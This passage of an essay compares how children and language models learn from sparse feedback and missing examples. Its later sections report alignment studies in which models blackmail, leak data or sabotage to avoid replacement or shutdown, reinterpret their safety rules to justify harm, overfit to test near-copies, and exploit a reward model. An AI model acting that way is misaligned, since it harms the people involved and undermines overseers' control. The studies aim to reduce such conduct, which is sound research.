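Researchers who think children learn from absence disagree about which absences matter. On one account, called entrenchment, hearing a verb often in some patterns makes a learner less willing to use it in any other. On another, called preemption, a learner comes to avoid a form only by hearing another used where it would have worked just as well. For example, "went" preempts "goed", and "she explained the news to him" preempts "she explained him the news".

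Some evidence supports entrenchment. Children are more likely to accept "vanish something" than "disappear something", and "disappear" is the more common verb. But Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, point out that people readily use some very common verbs in new ways. Someone can "snore his head off", and a dinosaur in a children's book "swam his friends to the mainland". If frequency alone blocked new uses, these should sound wrong. Preemption allows them because "he snored" doesn't mean the same thing as "he snored his head off", so hearing the first is no reason to expect the second to be wrong.

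An experiment by Patricia Brooks and Michael Tomasello supports preemption more directly. Six- and seven-year-olds learned an invented verb from sentences like "The cow is chamming". Some of them also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham". Those children were less than half as likely as the others to say "Ernie chammed the cow", presumably because they had learned another way to say it.

Boyd and Goldberg studied adjectives like "asleep", which English speakers don't put before a noun. People say "the boy that's asleep" but not "the asleep boy". In one experiment, adults who heard an invented adjective in sentences like "the pig that was ablim moved to the star" then tended to avoid "the ablim pig". In another, adults who heard "the hamster that's ablim and proud of himself" were more willing to put "ablim" before the noun. English doesn't allow "the proud of himself hamster", so the speaker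 had to put the description after the noun anyway. The learners apparently recognized that this could explain the absence of "the ablim hamster" and gave that absence less weight.

### Yang's objection

In *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence*, the linguist Charles Yang tested whether preemption would work on the speech that children hear. He searched about 180,000 utterances addressed to children for adjectives in relative clauses, as in "anything that is sharp". He found only 65 such utterances, with 46 different adjectives. Eighteen of these adjectives never appeared before a noun in the same material, so a learner relying on preemption should conclude that they can't appear there. That would be wrong for 12 of the 18, including "careful" and "jolly". The learner would also miss 9 of the 12 adjectives of the "asleep" type, because they never appeared in a relative clause. In a corpus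 of 4.3 million words, about a year's worth of speech for some children, only one of those nine did.

The reverse prediction also fails. Children hear "green" before a noun thousands of times and almost never in a relative clause, but they don't conclude that "the car that's green" is wrong.

These counts are strong evidence against preemption for this group of adjectives, at least in the simple version that Yang tested. A more careful learner that needed more than a single relative clause to draw a conclusion would avoid some of the false alarms but miss even more of the real restrictions. The counts are weaker evidence about verbs like "donate", which appear in the rival pattern every time someone uses them. Yang also objects more generally that comparing everything two hypotheses allow may be impossible to compute, and that ideal learners like Chater and Vitányi's aren't meant to describe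 how a child learns.

Yang's alternative uses only what children hear. Words like "asleep" go with modifiers such as "right", "well" and "wide", as in "wide awake" and "well aware". Words and phrases about place also go with such modifiers, as in "right here" and "right in the penalty box". Ordinary adjectives don't, and nobody says "the car is right red". Phrases about place can't go before a noun, so a child who puts "asleep" in the same class can infer that it can't either.

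In the corpus, 8 of the 12 adjectives occurred with such a modifier. Under Yang's Tolerance Principle, a learner can generalize a rule that applies to N words if it has at most N/ln N exceptions, which is 4.8 for 12 words. The learner could therefore generalize this rule even if the other four adjectives were all exceptions.

This explains how a few examples can settle the status of a whole class. But the same paradox arises a step earlier, because the child still has to learn that "the here delivery" is wrong. The explanation also relies on a strong constraint of its own, a fixed threshold for generalizing.

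### What language models learn from missing sentences

Researchers can control everything a language model trains on, which they cannot do with what a child hears. Leong and Linzen trained small models on 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker has encountered by adolescence. They measured how much less probability each model assigned to a passive sentence than to its active version. Across 28 verbs, this difference had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements. The correlation fell to 0.42 on a broader set of verbs from an earlier study, for which people's judgements were also less consistent.

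Leong and Linzen then removed sentences and trained the models again. In the original text "drop" occurred 3,279 times in the active and 1,146 times in the passive, while "last" occurred 723 times in the active and only 4 times in the passive. They deleted all but 18 of the passives with "drop", so that its ratio of passives to actives matched that of "last". They did the same for twelve pairs of verbs. Every time, the retrained models gave the passive of the altered verb lower acceptability scores, while their scores for the other verbs didn't change significantly. Since the deletions were the only change, this is good evidence that language models learn from how rarely a form appears.

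But in most cases the altered verb remained much more acceptable in the passive than the verb it was meant to match. Meaning also mattered. People find passives more natural when the action affects something, as dropping a cup does but lasting an hour doesn't. Passives of "cost" and "resemble" became more acceptable to the models when Leong and Linzen put these verbs into active sentences that had contained verbs like "drop", though the same change had no consistent effect on "last". Frequency and meaning each explained only part of the restriction.

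In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for preemption in 14 existing language models. They compared 20 verbs that have one dominant rival pattern with 20 equally common verbs that don't. In one model, LLaMA-2 7B, using the less usual pattern raised surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns a word a lower probability, by 2.36 bits per word for the first group and 0.91 for the second. Across verbs, the share of uses in the usual pattern predicted this increase well, and overall frequency predicted little of it.

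Guo and colleagues also trained a small model further on altered text. Tripling how often ten verbs appeared in their usual pattern raised the surprisal of the unusual pattern, relative to the usual one, by 0.73 bits, while tripling the unusual pattern lowered it by only 0.29 bits. They take this asymmetry as a sign of preemption, but acknowledge that the cause could be that the model had already seen far more of the usual pattern.

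Leong and Linzen find support for entrenchment and Guo and colleagues find that it matters little, but most of this disagreement comes from using the term differently. Leong and Linzen measure entrenchment by the ratio of active to passive uses. Guo and colleagues measure nearly the same quantity, the share of a verb's uses that follow the usual pattern, but call it preemption and use "entrenchment" for how often the verb occurs overall. Neither measure accounts for whether the missing form would have suited the context, which is what distinguishes preemption in Boyd and Goldberg's sense. Together the results show that language models respond to how often a verb occurs in one pattern relative to another, but not that they work out what a speaker could have said instead.

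### Learners that ignore absence

Language models learn to predict text, so they assign lower probability to sentences that never appear. A learner that only learns to separate right cases from wrong ones has no such reason to count a case's absence against it. Hsu and Griffiths compared the two kinds of learner on the same invented language in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*.

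The language had four verbs and three word orders. Each verb appeared in 18 correct sentences and 6 incorrect ones, labelled as such. This table shows how many times each combination appeared:

| Verb | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb 1 | 9 correct | 9 correct | 6 incorrect |
| Verb 2 | 3 incorrect | 18 correct | 3 incorrect |
| Verb 3 | 18 correct | 3 incorrect | 3 incorrect |
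| Verb 4 | 18 correct | never shown | 6 incorrect |

The test was whether a learner would accept verb 4 in order 2.

One learner was a generative model, which estimates how likely a speaker is to produce each sentence. It was the same kind of model that Perfors and colleagues used, and it trained only on the correct sentences. For each verb, it estimated the probability of each word order, accounting for how much verbs in this language tend to vary. Verb 4 appeared in the training data eighteen times in order 1 and never in order 2, so the model put the probability of order 2 close to zero and rejected the combination.

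The other was a discriminative model, which learns only to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. Hsu and Griffiths used logistic regression, which calculates

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·f + b)).

Here f lists the sentence's features, w contains a weight for each feature, and b is a constant. Each verb, each word order and each combination of the two had its own feature. The training sentences included order 2 in 27 correct sentences and 3 incorrect ones, and verb 4 in 18 correct sentences and 6 incorrect ones, so both features got positive weights. Verb 4 and order 2 never appeared together, so their combination had a weight of zero. The sum was positive, so the model accepted verb 4 in order 2.

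Hsu and Griffiths then taught the language to 22 people. Everyone received the same 96 sentences and the same information about which were correct. In one group, an adult character spoke all the correct sentences and a child character spoke all the incorrect ones. People in the other group judged each sentence and then found out whether they were right. Those who listened to the speakers overwhelmingly rejected verb 4 in order 2, while most of those who learned from corrections accepted it (p = 0.007).

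The sample is small, but being told "right" or "wrong" about one sentence at a time apparently led people to treat the sentences as arbitrary test items, which gave them no reason to infer anything from a missing sentence. The listeners did infer from absence, but this also led them to reject correct sentences. They accepted verb 1 in its two correct orders only about 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the other group, because many had assumed that each verb has just one order.

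A reward model is closer to the logistic regression than to the generative model, because its training doesn't depend on how likely anyone was to write the preferred or the rejected answer. This suggests that a reward model wouldn't score a kind of answer lower just because it was absent from the training data. That is an inference from Hsu and Griffiths's result, since they didn't test reward models. If raters preferred the more detailed answer on most subjects but never compared answers about drug doses, the reward model would probably score more detailed answers higher there too, just as the logistic regression classified verb 4 in order 2 as acceptable.

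The inference needs some qualification, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, which have already learned a lot about what people do and don't write. But even with a better reward model, the answers that raters compare would still come from the AI system, while the size principle applies when examples come from the concept. A kind of answer may be missing only because the system rarely writes it. Absence would be more informative in a collection of example answers written by people who were trying to illustrate the intended concept.

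### Teachers who choose their examples

A teacher who wants to be understood doesn't pick examples at random. To teach the word "dog", they would show a dalmatian, a poodle and a terrier. Three dalmatians from such a teacher therefore favour the narrow meaning, "dalmatian", by even more than 1,000 to 1. Goldman and Kearns's ideal teacher similarly showed two dogs that differed in every feature that didn't matter. A learner who expects a teacher to choose this way can treat whatever the examples share as part of the concept.

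Young children are sensitive to whether someone is teaching them. *Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference* reports six experiments with 312 preschoolers, who drew different conclusions from the same evidence depending on whether an adult produced it by accident, on purpose or as a demonstration for them. *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization* (Butler and Tomasello, 2016) extends earlier work on four-year-olds to 96 two-year-olds and 96 three-year-olds.

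In their main experiment, an adult picked up some paperclips with a magnetic tube. For some children she said "Look!" and showed them what it did. For others she did the same thing on purpose but without engaging the child, or appeared to drop the tube on the paperclips by accident. She then gave the child three identical tubes that weren't magnetic and left the room's table to them for 90 seconds. The more firmly a child believed that such tubes are magnetic, the longer the child should keep trying. Half of the children also heard her call the tubes "doffels". The average number of attempts was:

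| Age and label | Demonstrated | On purpose | By accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, "doffel" | 8.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 2, no label | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 3, "doffel" | 9.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 3, no label | 8.4 | 7.3 | 3.4 |

When the tubes had a name, children of both ages tried much harder after a demonstration than after seeing the adult use the tube for her own purposes. Without a name, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. A single demonstration with a named tube was enough for children to form a generalization and keep it through eight or nine failures.

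Butler and Tomasello also suggest that three-year-olds learned from what the adult didn't do. After seeing her use the tube on purpose, they averaged 4.1 attempts if it had a name and 7.3 if it didn't. Perhaps they reasoned that if being magnetic mattered for doffels, she would have pointed it out. That would be a sophisticated use of implicit negative evidence, but the support for it is thin. Each group had only 16 children, and a standard test of the difference, using the reported averages and spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.13. A follow-up experiment adds a little support. When the adult mentioned "the doffel" only once, in passing, three-year-olds still tried harder after a demonstration, but two-year-olds didn't.

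### When silence misleads

A learner that draws conclusions from what it never observes can go wrong when it misjudges why something is absent. If the three dalmatians came from a kennel that keeps no other breed, the odds of 1,000 to 1 don't hold. Helpful teaching carries the same risk. Butler and Tomasello mention research in which preschoolers saw an adult demonstrate one thing a toy could do and concluded that the toy did nothing else, which is a mistake if the adult stopped early.

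Raters may also never have seen the case in question. Answers leaning towards traditional values, for example, were missing from most of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary samples. If such answers are scarce among the winners, a system can't conclude that people dislike them, because raters rarely had the chance to choose them. It would need to compare how often raters chose these answers with how often they could have, much as the adults in Boyd and Goldberg's study discounted sentences in which "the ablim hamster" was never an option.

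Silence about a fault is harder to interpret, because the rater did see the answer. Suppose a system does something ten times without anyone objecting. If it assumes that a rater would object to a real fault half the time, the odds that the behaviour is acceptable rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If raters would actually object only one time in a hundred, the correct factor is about 1.1. If they can't detect the fault at all, the factor is 1, and their silence is no evidence that the behaviour is acceptable, however often it is repeated.

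The right factor probably differs between faults in the same answer. Given what Xing says about hurried raters, their silence about clumsy wording may be informative even when their silence about a false date isn't. A record of what each rater checked would let a learner treat the two silences differently, but a click on the better answer doesn't provide that record.

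## The view that pretraining and stated reasons supply what corrections lack

A rater who writes "the date in the second paragraph is wrong" leaves much less doubt about the objection than one who only clicks a rating. But the comment only helps a learner that already has the concept of a date. Language models acquire such concepts in pretraining, before anyone corrects them. They learn to predict vast amounts of text, and it is hard to predict what people write about dates, honesty or cheap food without picking up something like the concepts those people use.

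People who hold the third view conclude that feedback only has to select the intended concept, not build it, because the model already contains it. They add that a stated reason selects the concept better than a verdict does, because words can name it directly.

This is compatible with the view that a learner needs a constraint, since pretraining would supply one. But corrections still can't separate two concepts that agree on every case the teacher brings up. Stated reasons are supposed to help the learner tell them apart.

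### What pretraining leaves for feedback to do

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a detailed version of the claim that feedback selects among characters a model has already learned. Text contains many people with different aims and habits, so a model that learns to predict text also learns to imitate many kinds of character. Later training then picks out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. In the strictest form of this idea, each training example is evidence about which character is speaking, and it makes the characters who would have given that answer more probable and the others less so.

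Some support for this view comes from patterns of activity that researchers have found inside models, which correspond to traits such as sycophancy and sarcasm. These patterns are strong when the model processes human writing that displays the trait, and if researchers boost them artificially, the assistant displays it too. The tools that pick out such patterns in a pretrained model usually still work after later training, which suggests that later training reuses much of what was there. Marks and colleagues warn that reused patterns may be easier to find than new ones. They also cite mixed evidence on how much later training can add. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained new abilities.

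They also describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers selected a model's behavior using statements alone. The researchers trained the model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never trained on an example of Pangolin doing so. The model could already write German, so it only needed to learn when to use it.

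### One set of cheese preferences, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated reasons can settle what a model learns from ambiguous examples. A model spec is a document describing how a developer's model should behave. Their method trains the model on documents that discuss the spec, after pretraining but before the usual training on examples.

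The examples in their simplest experiment were chat transcripts in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like things that most people can afford, because they like American things, or just because they like those cheeses.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences. One explained them by the value of affordability, and the other by attachment to America. For each spec, they produced varied documents and trained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small pretrained model from Meta, on them. Then they trained both copies on the same cheese transcripts and tested them on other subjects.

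The two copies generalized differently. The one with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the one with the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues also tested copies that had the documents but not the cheese transcripts. These shifted less towards the values in their specs, so the transcripts also contributed to the shift.

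The result supports both halves of the argument. Affordability and attachment to America predict the cheese preferences equally well, so the transcripts don't change the odds between them, and adding more of the same kind wouldn't either. That is why identical examples could lead to two different concepts. The documents changed the odds before the transcripts were used. They were the only difference between the copies, so the stated reasons must have caused the difference in what the copies learned.

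The transcripts were positive examples rather than corrections, but correcting "I prefer Brie" to "I prefer cream cheese" would have fitted both values just as well. More importantly, the "reason" was a collection of documents rather than a remark. In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of these documents (a token is a word or part of one). People don't have to write them all, since a language model can produce them from a spec, but they contain far more text than a parent's remark that "it has hooves".

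### Agents that are about to be replaced

The larger experiment tested more consequential behaviour than the one about cheese. A model works as a company's email agent and reads emails indicating that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment explained why fear of termination can distort judgement, and why "the end justifies the means" is unreliable reasoning for a system that knows little about its situation. It even drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training examples were short conversations that followed the spec, with no emails or tools. Li and colleagues compared their method with a version of deliberative alignment, which trains a model on examples that include written reasoning but skips the documents. These are the shares of tests in which two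 of Alibaba's open models misbehaved:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues write that neither documents nor examples alone work nearly as well as the two combined. This is clearly true for Qwen2.5-32B but overstated for Qwen3-32B, where the reasoned examples alone produced most of the reduction.

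They also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer if the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. With enough examples that included reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B did as well without the documents. Both versions then misbehaved too rarely for the test to show a difference between them, and Li and colleagues accept that they need harder tests.

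So documents may make little difference to a developer with plenty of examples. But they helped most when examples were scarce, which is the situation with sparse feedback. Training on many examples did catch up, but those examples also contained written reasoning. This result shows that many explained examples can replace an explained spec, but not that a model can do without explanations.

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) offers a better case for doing without stated reasons. The researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. The improvements spread beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when people or programs tried to undermine them. If rewards can do this, stated reasons may speed up learning without being necessary. But reinforcement learning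 usually involves scoring a very large number of answers, so this feedback is hardly sparse either.

### Rules and the reasons behind them

A learner has to interpret the words of a stated reason too, as Kripke's pupil had to interpret "count". An AI system could in theory read a principle in a way its writers never intended.

Li and colleagues found models doing something like this. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the last split the rules into many detailed subrules until it was as long as the explained version. They gave the models equal amounts of training data for each spec. Some models trained on the bare rules then reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions, which Li and colleagues call "policy misuse". It was less common with the longer specs:

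| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

Adding explanations to the bare rules nearly eliminated the problem, so explanations can do more than give the model extra words to twist. This may be because a reading that defeats a rule's purpose is harder to defend once the spec has stated that purpose. Overall misbehaviour also fell with both longer specs, the one with explanations and the one with subrules, so detailed rules are a reasonable alternative where the author can foresee the cases. An explanation might extend to cases the author didn't foresee, but these tests can't show how far, because they all involve the same sort of temptation.

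### Ten thousand refusals

Anthropic found the same problem in its own Claude models, which in tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company tried to fix this, with experiments mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured misbehaviour as an average over three scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

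They first generated scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained on those. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the transcripts, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. The model resisted the temptation in the new transcripts too, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation and less likely to ignore the opportunity altogether. Training on these transcripts cut misbehaviour to about 3%. The pattern was similar when the researchers limited each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain it.

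One explanation is that a silent refusal fits too many concepts. A model that doesn't blackmail anyone may be following a principle, but it may also just have been doing its assigned task or not have noticed the opportunity. Ethical reasoning in the response rules out most of these readings.

In their best dataset, a user, rather than the model, is tempted to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The user asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the near-copies with ethical reasoning, which had reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

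That broader assessment matters because training on near-copies of a test can improve the test result and little else. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such near-copies, and it then almost never committed blackmail in the tests. But in situations very different from those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently learned something narrower than its developers intended, as the coin agent did.

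#### Revising answers against written principles

Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to make the advice dataset. Claude drafted a question based on a section of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the company's principles for Claude, and then improved the question. Next, it wrote an answer under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it was given the relevant section, reviewed the whole conversation, and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

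When the researchers left out the revision of the questions, misbehaviour after training was 2%, about the same as with the full procedure. When they left out the revision of the answers, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So nearly all the value of the advice about dilemmas depended on revising the answers.

Kutasov and colleagues say that "the reasons matter more than the actions". The rewrite is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it could change anything in an answer that didn't fit the constitution, including the advice itself. The drop from 15% to 3% is better evidence, since both sets of transcripts showed the model resisting temptation. But the extra instructions may have changed the responses' tone or care as well as their reasoning. A cleaner experiment would add or remove only the explanation and keep the rest of each response the same.

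The rewrite does show how a short document can stand in for many human corrections. People wrote the principles once, and a model applied them to every answer. But if the model misinterprets a principle, it will repeat that error throughout the dataset.

### What a critique adds to a verdict

Specs and constitutions give reasons in advance, while a critique gives them in response to a particular mistake. A critique is therefore closer to an ordinary correction, and researchers can compare it directly with a verdict given without reasons.

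In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of correction on mathematics and science problems. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding correct answers until more training no longer helped. It still failed 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. They then gave it its failed solutions with one of the three corrections and asked it to try again. It solved 7% of these questions when told only that its solution was incorrect, 7% when also given the right answer, and 55% when given a step-by-step critique of its reasoning.

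They explain the advantage with a simple model of search. Suppose a solution has five steps, each with ten options, and only one combination is right. A learner that hears only "wrong" may need 99,999 corrections to find it. If the critic points out the first mistaken step each time, 45 corrections are enough, because the learner has at most nine wrong options to eliminate at each step. If the critic also says what the step should have been, five are enough. In general, for L steps with S options each, the number of corrections needed grows roughly as Sᴸ if the critic says only "wrong", as S × L if the critic locates the first mistake, and as L if the critic also corrects it.

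This argument works only if the critic knows the solution and the problem breaks into separate steps, conditions that a proof often meets but a condolence letter doesn't.

It also concerns repairing one answer, whereas the question about concepts depends on what carries over to other problems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured that too, by training models on their corrected solutions and testing them on other problems. Averaged over eight tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.6% after training with bare verdicts, 45.3% with verdicts and answers, and 47.1% with critiques. Critiques had an eightfold advantage on the criticized questions, but led by only two or three percentage points on new ones.

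A stronger critic doesn't seem to be essential. When a second model, Qwen3-8B, criticized its own attempts, it averaged 68.1% after training, compared with 68.3% in the main experiment.

#### Critiques for the reward model

Critiques can also train the reward model, which judges nearly every answer in the teacher's place. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared written feedback with scores from the same source. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a scarce human expert and wrote a detailed assessment of each sampled story before scoring it. A second copy of Qwen3-8B served as the reward model and learned to judge stories as Opus did.

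One version of the reward model learned only from the scores. Within 200 training steps, the policy was exploiting it, so the reward model's scores kept rising while the expert's fell. Fresh scores from the expert corrected the reward model, but in every round the policy soon began exploiting new flaws. Another version learned to reproduce the full text of the same number of assessments. It held up much better, and the policy ended up as good as one trained directly on the expert's scores.

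Ye and Benton then ran a smaller version with 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 in each later round. It closed about 80% of the gap between the untrained policy and the best achievable one. Written feedback alone worked just as well as written feedback with scores, so the scores apparently added no useful information.

This is some of the most direct evidence that reasons improve on verdicts, but it has weaknesses. The expert was a language model, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Also, one reward model wrote out an assessment before scoring while the other gave a score immediately, so some of the advantage may come from writing the assessment rather than from what the expert said.

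A handful of reasons was not enough either. Without retraining the reward model, Ye and Benton also gave it a written grading guide, drawn up from ten of the expert's assessments at a time. This closed at most 35% of the gap, and later revisions added little.

Another weakness of verdicts is that a model can get them right for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examined reward models that explain their choices, and found flawed reasoning behind 20 to 30% of the choices that matched the human label. Training on labels alone rewards these choices as much as well-reasoned ones. Adding a reward for critiques that resemble human ones gave significantly better results.

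### Knowing a principle without following it

Models can learn to state a value without reliably acting on it. In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind adapted the methods of Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. Their early models got better at naming the intended traits when asked about important values, but didn't reliably show those traits in conversation. The team spent weeks without getting useful results from training on documents, which often damaged the model's general abilities. Eventually, the documents improved results on most of the safety tests, while example conversations improved results on all of them to some degree.

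Kutasov and colleagues saw a related gap. After training on documents about the constitution, a model gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". But their experimental models that recalled the constitution better also committed less blackmail, so what the models could recite was somewhat connected to how they behaved.

The most discouraging result is from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, including why those systems avoided behaving badly. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

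On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on documents about good and bad AI systems usually did equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without documents. The copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did best on a test of concern for people's well-being. On agent tasks, the three copies did about equally well overall. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made the subject more prominent in the model.

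This is strong evidence against the idea that a model will behave well just because it has read about good behaviour. It is weaker evidence against model spec midtraining, in which the documents explain the developer's principles and the model then trains on examples of following them. Li and colleagues also got poor results from documents alone.

It is harder to reconcile with another result from Kutasov and colleagues. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, then only on general chat data, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Their documents were partly about Claude, whereas OpenAI's were about other AI systems, which might explain the difference. But the models, the later training and the tests also differed.

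### Concepts that are missing, or not what their names suggest

Feedback can't select a concept that the model doesn't have. Marks and colleagues give examples of traits that are rare in human writing because they make little sense for humans, such as being comfortable with no lasting memory, or working with many copies of oneself. They recommend adding documents about characters with such traits to the training data. That may work, but the developer is then teaching the concept rather than selecting it, which reduces the promised saving in feedback.

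Pretraining also supplies concepts that developers don't want. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's blackmail came largely from fiction about dangerous AI. Most of its safety training was ordinary chats, so when it acted as an agent in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on how AI systems behave in stories. In one test, it misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

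Even when a model has the right concept, examples can select a neighbouring one. Google DeepMind trained Gemini on conversations in which it asked for clarification, to teach it to do so when a question is unclear. The model started asking all the time, even about "What is 1+1?" Each conversation was reasonable, but together they fitted "always ask" just as well as "ask when it's unclear". Gold's theorem involves the same difficulty, since positive examples never contradict a guess that is too broad. Gemini had surely seen plenty of text in which people answer simple questions without asking for clarification, but that didn't prevent the mistake. The team recommends mixing in ordinary conversations, and suspects that documents work better if they also explain when a trait shouldn't apply.

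A final difficulty is that a model's concept may not match the words people use for it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' behaviour on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They then tried to predict these side effects.

The similarity between two values' written descriptions, as judged by a standard text-comparison model, barely predicted how training on one value would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the models' internal activity when they applied the values was a better predictor, with correlations of up to 0.45. The patterns of similarity among the values were also much the same from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.84, which fits the claim that pretraining gives models a shared stock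 of value concepts. But training on one of these concepts seems to affect others in ways that their descriptions don't reveal. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

The descriptions in that study were phrases of 10 to 25 words, and the models didn't train on them. A spec that explains what empathy is for, and when accuracy should take priority over it, might have more predictable effects.

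## Children's overextended words and what corrects them

Children are a good test of whether a bare correction is enough. They start without pretraining on text, they make many mistakes in front of people who know the right answer, and nearly all of them end up using everyday words as adults do. One common mistake is overextension, which means using a word for more things than adults do, such as calling a cow a "dog". If "no, that's a cow" can fix a concept, the effect should be visible in children.

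### A third of early words

Rescorla (1980), in *Overextension in Early Language Development*, followed six first-born children from about their first birthday until they were 18 to 20 months old. Their mothers kept diaries of each new word and what the child used it for. The first 75 or so words from each child came to 445 in total, and the children overextended a third of them. That fraction is probably a high estimate, because a single odd use was enough to count a word as overextended and the mothers were repeatedly asked about errors. Twelve common words, among them "car", "ball", "dog" and "hot", made up 37% of the overextended ones.

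In 55% of the overextended uses, the child applied the word to something in the same adult category, such as "truck" for a bus or "apple" for an orange. Another 19% relied on a resemblance between unrelated things, as when a child called a centipede a "comb". In the remaining quarter, the child seemed to be saying something about an object rather than naming it. One child said "doll" about the place in the crib where the doll usually lay, and another said "Dada" about their father's shoes. Telling the second child "no, those are shoes" would correct a naming mistake the child probably hadn't made.

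Some of the errors followed complicated rules. One boy had played with the buzzer on his parents' alarm clock and listened to his father's watch before he said "clock". He then used the word for clocks, watches, meters, timers, bracelets, a buzzing radio and an emblem on the dishwasher. Rescorla traces this to four features: ticking, buzzing, having a dial and being worn on the wrist. Any one of them was enough, so no set of required features matches the boy's rule. Hearing that a bracelet isn't a clock might have removed being worn on the wrist from his rule, but he would still have called the buzzing radio a clock.

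Four of the children used "hot" for hot things, cold things, and forbidden or frightening things, such as fragile glassware or a sharp pin. Parents probably say "hot!" mostly when a child is reaching for something dangerous, so what the child hears fits "don't touch" about as well as "high temperature". The coin agent faced the same ambiguity, but all four children used "hot" correctly by the end of the study.

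Of the words that children overextended among their first 25 or so, 63% had been used normally for at least a month first. A parent who checked during that month would have concluded that the child knew the word.

### The wrong concept or only the wrong word

A child who calls a strawberry an "apple" may think that strawberries are apples, or may know the difference and be unable to come up with "strawberry". Rescorla saw children pick out the strawberry when asked for it and call it "apple" minutes later. One child responded correctly to at least five vehicle names but called all the vehicles "car". Children also made errors of understanding. One child who was asked for a car chose a toy train.

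Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, tested understanding in 99 children, in two groups averaging 21 and 27 months old. The researchers measured which animal puppet the children looked at when they heard "dog", "cat" or "cow". When one of the puppets matched the word, the children preferred it. When none matched, a child with too broad a meaning might be expected to settle for one of the wrong animals. The children showed no preference in these trials for "dog" and "cat", but they did for "cow". Children who had overextended words in their own speech did no differently from those who hadn't.

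Naigles and Gelman conclude that errors in speech aren't a reliable guide to what a child thinks a word means. The children's lack of preference between two wrong puppets is weak evidence by itself, since a child for whom "dog" meant any animal would find both equally good. But that child should also have had no preference when a dog was present, and the children did. Both results could still fit a looser meaning, in which dogs are the best examples and other animals are poor but acceptable ones.

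Ferreira Pinto and Xu, in *A computational theory of child overextension*, show how one set of concepts can produce errors in speech and far fewer in understanding. Their model measures the distance d between two things by combining their distance in a taxonomy, in appearance and in people's word associations. It turns this into a similarity,

sim = e^(−d²/h),

where h determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. To name an object, the model scores every word it knows by

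similarity of the object to the word's usual meaning × how often children hear the word,

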